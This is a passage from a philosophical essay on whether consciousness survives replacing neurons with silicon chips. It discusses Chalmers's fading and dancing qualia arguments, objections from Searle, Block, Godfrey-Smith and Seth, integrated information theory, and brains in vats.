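If experience vanished at one stage of the replacement, surgeons could switch a patient's pain on and off by swapping one neuron back and forth. Chalmers adds that no known basic law of nature contains such a jump. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, Bifurcation and Fading Qualia*, caution that an abrupt change doesn't always need an abrupt cause. For example, a neuron's voltage can rise smoothly until the neuron suddenly fires. But the imagined operation leaves all the firing unchanged, so the tipping point would have to lie in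 something other than the brain's activity, such as the amount of living tissue left.

To show what fading experience would involve, Chalmers imagines Joe, a patient halfway through the replacement, at a basketball game. Joe shouts about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only pale pink and murky brown, and he complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. When experience fades in ordinary life, such as when people fall asleep, their abilities fade too, but Joe can still sort shades that now look the same to him. Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, and Joe's is not.

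Chalmers accepts that experience could come in degrees, so his argument differs from the heap paradox, which concludes that one grain of sand is a heap because removing a grain never matters. He objects to what Joe would have to be like. He grants that Joe involves no contradiction, and claims only that such people are very unlikely in the actual world.

### A switch between two circuits

The first argument leaves open whether the silicon patient might have different experiences, such as seeing blue where they used to see red. Patients with only some neurons replaced could then see intermediate colours without being badly wrong about anything. Chalmers has a second argument for this case.

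He divides the operation into ten stages. Red and blue are so different that nobody could get from one to the other in ten unnoticeable steps, so some pair of neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. These two brains differ in only a tenth of their parts, which are neurons in one and chips in the other. The surgeons build the chip version of that tenth, install it in the patient's head beside the neurons, and add a switch that controls which of the two affects the rest of the brain.

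The patient looks at an apple and flips the switch. By assumption, the colour they experience changes. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals from either circuit, so the patient doesn't react or think that anything has happened, even when paying full attention and flipping the switch repeatedly. If silicon dulled pain, the pain of a burned hand would fade and return with the switch, while the patient's complaints stayed the same. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's case. He allows that the patient could miss a tiny difference, such as that between two almost identical reds.

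Dennett's *Where Am I?* (1978) is a comic story with a similar switch. Scientists remove Dennett's brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. They also build a computer copy of the brain, called Hubert, and send it all the signals that the brain receives. The switch determines whether the brain or Hubert controls the body. Dennett flips it back and forth, sometimes in mid-sentence, and notices no difference except the click.

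The story is weaker evidence for substrate independence than it seems, because the brain and Hubert both keep running. Even if Hubert felt nothing, the brain would still receive every sight and sound from the body after Hubert took over. The body would also still do what the brain commanded, because Hubert would be issuing the same commands. The brain would think it was still in charge, so we would expect the switch to go unnoticed whether or not Hubert is conscious. Chalmers avoids this problem by replacing a part within a single brain, and he allows that the surgeons could destroy the old part.

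At the end of the story, Dennett flips the switch during a lecture, and whichever of the brain and the computer had not been in control starts speaking and desperately thanks him. The two had drifted slightly apart two weeks earlier, and the difference had grown rapidly. Since then, the one not in control had been hearing its own voice say things it didn't mean.

### Losing experience while the voice goes on

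In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle suggested that if a patient's neurons were gradually replaced, their conscious experience might shrink while their behaviour stayed normal. In his example, a doctor holds up a red object, and the patient wants to cry out that they are going blind but hears their own voice say "I see a red object in front of me."

Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to happen somewhere in the brain. The remaining neurons do what they would have done without the surgery, and the chips do what the neurons they replaced would have done, so nothing in the brain could hold a new belief such as "I'm going blind". The trapped speaker in Dennett's story is different because he has a whole brain or computer of his own, which has stopped doing the same thing as the other one.

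This reply works against the patient who panics, but not against one like Joe, whose experience shrinks without his realising it. Searle would have to accept that such a patient is possible. He also thought experience might shrink because, in his view, brains have causal powers that a program lacks, and he left it to biologists to discover them. Functionalists ask what these powers could be, other than the ways neurons affect one another, which the chips reproduce.

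### Whether the patient would notice

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a rational person who pays attention can tell when their experience changes a great deal. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that this holds for the switch. Noticing a change presumably requires the front of the brain to receive a different signal, and the set-up ensures that it never does. He therefore finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real difference.

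The argument is also circular. It is meant for people who wouldn't trust a fully silicon patient's claim to be in pain, but they have no obvious reason to trust the same claim from a half-silicon patient, so they can accept that Joe is mistaken. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, Seth (2025) reports a similar objection from Block. If experience depends on neurons, replacing them will change it, and the patient may not notice. People often miss large changes in a picture when something briefly interrupts their view, but this comparison is weak because they usually see the change once they attend to the right place.

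Block gave a better example, from colour vision, on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape in January 2026. The L and M cones normally contain different pigments. One genetic fault puts the M pigment into both kinds, and another puts the L pigment into both. Either fault alone makes it hard to tell red from green, but someone with both would have the two pigments swapped. Geneticists can calculate that such people exist. On certain assumptions about the wiring behind the cones, they see red where others see green, yet they sort colours normally and use the usual words.

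These people are not a counterexample to Chalmers, because their organisation differs from other people's, with red light exciting the cells in them that green light excites in others. But they would show that two people can talk and behave alike while having different experiences, so unchanged reports after an operation would not prove that the experience was unchanged.

Chalmers has a strong reply, which is that the atoms in everyone's brain are constantly being replaced, and nobody thinks this changes how colours look to us without our noticing. If experience depended on the brain's material as well as its organisation, it might be changing all the time. Anyone who thinks silicon would make a difference therefore has to explain why replacing atoms doesn't.

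### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Chalmers assumes that the chip does everything the neuron did. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, thinks this is impossible because a different material can match a neuron's function only to some degree. A chip may respond a millisecond late, or two signals that used to arrive together may arrive slightly apart. These tiny differences add up as the surgeons replace more neurons, changing both the brain's activity and the patient's behaviour. The patient's experience could then change too, "first a little, then a lot", without the patient being strangely mistaken about it.

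Godfrey-Smith credits much of this to the philosopher Rosa Cao, who published her version in 2022. One of her examples is nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal. Most chemical messengers act on receptors at particular places, but nitric oxide passes straight through cell membranes and spreads in all directions, so a chip would need to detect it at an enormous number of points. Cao argues that evolution has produced many such dependencies because there was no selective pressure to keep a neuron's signalling separate from the rest of its chemistry.

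The engineer Adrian Thompson saw something similar in electronics when he used a procedure modelled on evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. According to Seth, some of the circuits relied on how far their parts were from the power supply, and others worked only at particular room temperatures. A diagram of their connections would not have been enough to copy them.

Chalmers argues that a chip need not match a neuron's timing exactly, because the neuron's own timing varies. If, for example, a neuron fires between 9 and 11 milliseconds after a given input, a chip that fires after 10.4 milliseconds has done something the neuron might have done. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change with use, so this range keeps moving, and comparing single responses misses how the effects build up. Each is partly right, because a neuron's random variation is a reason to accept random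 errors in the chip, but not to accept a chip that is always late or never learns. Engineers could in principle correct both faults, but nobody knows how closely a copy would have to match the original for the patient to have the same experiences.

Even if Cao is right, the principle Chalmers defends could still be true, because it applies only to systems that share a brain's organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with only neurons and similar cells being able to have that organisation. In that case, the principle would be little use to someone who wanted to build a silicon brain.

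Godfrey-Smith also thinks such a brain would lack the slower, widespread rhythms of voltage that neurons take part in besides sending impulses to particular targets. An EEG picks up these rhythms. In 2020, Martyna Grabowska, Bruno van Swinderen and their colleagues studied them in fruit flies by showing each fly a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger one. When the researchers used light to switch on a reward circuit and so linked the smaller object with reward, the flies attended to it more, and a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second fell into step with its flicker. Godfrey-Smith suggests that such rhythms help to explain why an experience includes sights, posture and mood all at once.

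The experiment links the rhythms to attention, but a fly's attending to something doesn't show whether it feels anything. Block has objected that if the rhythms mattered so much to experience, flickering electric lights ought to disturb experience more than they do. Functionalists can add that if the rhythms affect when neurons fire, they are part of the brain's organisation, and the chips have to reproduce them. If the rhythms don't affect firing, it is hard to see how they could direct a fly's attention.

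### Living matter

Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, although he allows that life need not involve carbon. He starts from the idea that perceptions are the brain's best guesses about the causes of its signals. Guesses about the inside of the body serve mainly to regulate it, for example by keeping blood pressure within limits, and he thinks emotions are experiences of this regulation. Every cell also works to keep itself alive. Unlike a computer, a living system constantly rebuilds the parts that do the rebuilding, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production.

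He cites a 2023 study by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who proposed that some of a neuron's impulses protect it from harmful by-products of its metabolism. If they are right, part of the firing that functionalists want to copy happens because the neuron is alive.

Seth can therefore answer the question about changing atoms. A neuron replaces its own molecules as part of being alive, whereas a surgeon who replaces the neuron with a chip removes a living cell. This distinction is principled, but no one has yet shown that it matters to experience.

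Functionalists can reply that a chip could also copy the protective impulses. The chip would store a number that rose with use, and it would fire when the number got too high. Nothing in the chip would be in danger, but the neurons next to it would receive the same signals.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* invited replies to Seth's article for publication in 2026. A blog post, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, quotes or summarises several. Leonard Dung reduces Seth's case to two premises: only living systems can have a certain feature, and consciousness requires that feature. He finds little support for the second. Matthias Michel points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also regulate themselves as Seth describes. So do people in dreamless sleep. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea similarly object that Seth offers no test of whether the features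 he describes are present only when consciousness is. Schwitzgebel disputes the first premise, arguing that a robot could produce and maintain itself.

The isolated hemispheres that Colombo's team studied support Michel's point, since they were alive but probably had little or no awareness. Life isn't enough for consciousness, but the replies don't rule out that it is necessary, as oxygen is for a fire. They show that Seth has described features of a conscious brain without identifying which ones make it conscious.

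Rouleau and Levin (2023) make a broader case for substrate independence in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*. They point out that animals with very different brains learn and make decisions in similar ways, and that slime moulds, which have no neurons, can learn too. They think it unlikely that every conscious being in the universe uses the same circuits as humans. But their evidence is about learning and decisions, and they acknowledge that no one can measure experience directly.

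### Block and the meat machines

Block's article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) distinguishes a role, such as adding two numbers, from whatever performs it, such as an abacus or an electronic calculator. Computational functionalists think that if a machine does the right computations, how it does them doesn't matter for consciousness. Block suspects that it does matter, but unlike Seth he isn't concerned with the material. On Mindscape he agreed that neurons might work with different ions, or perhaps even with silicon, provided that the mechanism was similar. Likewise, an abacus could have wooden or iron beads, but an electronic calculator uses a different mechanism.

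Block's candidate mechanism is the way brains switch between electrical and chemical signals. An impulse travels electrically along a neuron, which then usually releases a chemical that starts a new electrical signal in the next cell. Comb jellies, a group of marine animals, seem to have had a purely electrical nervous system for at least part of their history, and they never gave rise to more complex animals. Block calls his idea speculation and considers it about as plausible as the functionalist alternative.

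Godfrey-Smith explains the switching by its benefit to learning. An animal with chemical connections can learn more because they are easier to strengthen or weaken. He doesn't see why switching between the two kinds of signal should feel like anything.

*Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post from October 2025, gives a functionalist reply that whatever performs a role has a role of its own at a finer level. The chemical that crosses a synapse, for instance, performs its role because of its effect on the next cell. On this view, Block and the functionalists disagree about how detailed the description has to be, and a computer model that included the chemistry would satisfy him. Block would say that it wouldn't, because the computer would only calculate what the chemicals do, without any chemical crossing a synapse.

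### Two switches and a computer

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts together determine more about its past and future states than they do separately. Under this theory, consciousness depends on which parts physically act on which others, so a machine's program matters only through what it makes the parts do.

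Suppose two switches, A and B, are each on or off, and at every tick of a clock each takes the state the other just had. If A is now on and B is off, then one tick ago A was off and B was on. The pair's present state therefore identifies one of four possible past states, which is two bits of information. A switch's present state alone gives no information about its own past, because that state came from the other switch.

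A computer can simulate the switches by storing their states in two memory cells, a and b. The processor copies a into a spare cell, then b into a, then the spare cell into b. The cells then hold the states the switches would have had. But cell a never acts directly on cell b, and each cell keeps its state between these operations.

| | Linked switches, at each tick | Memory cells, between operations |
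|---|---|---|
| Where each part's next state comes from | the other part | itself |
| What the pair reveals about its past | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| What the parts reveal separately | 0 + 0 bits | 1 + 1 bits |
| What only the pair reveals | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The theory's actual measure is more complicated, because it also covers the future and depends on the weakest link in the system. In 2024, Graham Findlay, Tononi and their colleagues applied it to a simple computer that simulated a small network of on-off units. The computer did everything the network did, but by the theory's measure it consisted of small, separate systems that didn't match the network. They conclude that a conventional computer could simulate a person's neurons without having that person's experience.

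Integrated information theory doesn't require living tissue. It requires parts that remain separate and act on one another, so if each chip acted on its neighbours as the old neuron did, the silicon patient might feel everything. Chalmers extends his own argument to a case where tiny people replace the neurons and gradually take over one another's jobs, until a single person does them all with written notes. He thinks the whole arrangement would still be conscious, although the person inside it would not have its experiences. Under integrated information theory it wouldn't be conscious, because marks on paper don't act on one another.

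Functionalists object that, if the theory is right, the simulated person would still believe and say that their hand hurt, and would be as wrong as Joe. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and his colleagues pointed out that any network with feedback has an equivalent without feedback that gives the same responses for a limited time. Under the theory the second network has no experience, yet its reports would match the first one's, so no experiment that relies on reports could confirm the difference. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that, under the theory, some simple, regular grids of logic gates would also be highly conscious, although they do almost nothing. Tononi accepted that such a grid could be conscious. Most people will think that counts against the theory, but intuition may be a poor guide here, since people also find it hard to believe that neurons feel pain.

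### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Seth writes that nothing gets wet in a weather-forecasting computer, however detailed its model of a storm. He thinks a model of a brain may produce no experience for the same reason.

Other simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 gives 42, and it has really added them. A storm has to contain wind and water, whereas any process that gets from the two numbers to their sum in a suitable way is an addition. On Mindscape, Block grouped reasoning with addition. He grouped freezing with storms, because a computer can carry out every calculation that describes freezing without any liquid turning solid. He thinks we don't know which group consciousness belongs to.

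Carroll objected that a person inside the simulated storm would say they were getting wet. Seth replied that this assumes a simulated person can experience anything. He is right, but the comparison with storms assumes just as much, because it treats experience as something like wetness, which no calculation can produce.

A simulated storm doesn't flood real houses, but a simulated brain controlling a real body would make it wince, complain and stay away from hot pans. Functionalists can take this as a sign that pain is less like a storm than like addition, which a computer really performs when it simulates it. Their opponents can say that the brain's information processing causes this behavior, and that in humans the processing happens to come with pain. To settle this, the two sides would have to detect pain independently of everything it makes people do, and nobody can.

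Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, argues that a simulated brain would probably have experiences with a similar structure but a different texture, somewhat as a film transferred from 35 mm to digital keeps its story. The simulation would still say that nothing had changed, because it would recall its earlier experiences in the new texture. His view assumes that every physical thing has some experience, for which there is little evidence, but it raises the possibility that a simulated burn would not feel like a burn.

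### Where this leaves a living brain

Most of these objections to a silicon brain don't affect a living one. A brain in a vat would still have nitric oxide, voltage rhythms, metabolism and chemical synapses, and its neurons would still act on one another. The device that replaced the body could be an ordinary computer, and it wouldn't need to feel anything. It could use a simulated storm to work out which impulses the skin would send, and the brain might then feel soaked even though there was no water.

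| Position | Ordinary computer running a model of a brain | Living brain with artificial signals |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism (Chalmers) | feels the same, if the model is detailed enough | feels the same |
| Searle | feels nothing | feels the same |
| Block | may feel nothing | feels the same |
| Godfrey-Smith | feels nothing without brain-like electrical activity | probably feels the same, if it can sense and act |
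| Seth | very unlikely to feel anything | unclear |
| Integrated information theory | doesn't share the brain's experience | feels the same, if it reaches the same state |
| Enactive view | feels nothing without a working loop | feels the same only in a loop that amounts to a body |

Searle, who was the most emphatic about the living brain, wrote in *Intentionality* (1983) that each of us is already a brain in a vat, the vat being the skull. Under integrated information theory, input matters only because it helps put the brain into a particular state, so even with recorded input the experience would be the same if the brain reached that state.

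Seth's view is the hardest to classify. If he requires only that the neurons be alive, a brain in a vat meets the requirement, and in a paper with Bayne and Massimini he takes seriously the possibility that isolated brain tissue is conscious. But he also holds that we have experiences "with, through, and because of our living bodies", and a brain in a vat would be regulating a simulated body whose failure couldn't kill it. To address this, the builders could make the brain's oxygen supply depend on how well it kept the simulated heart beating.
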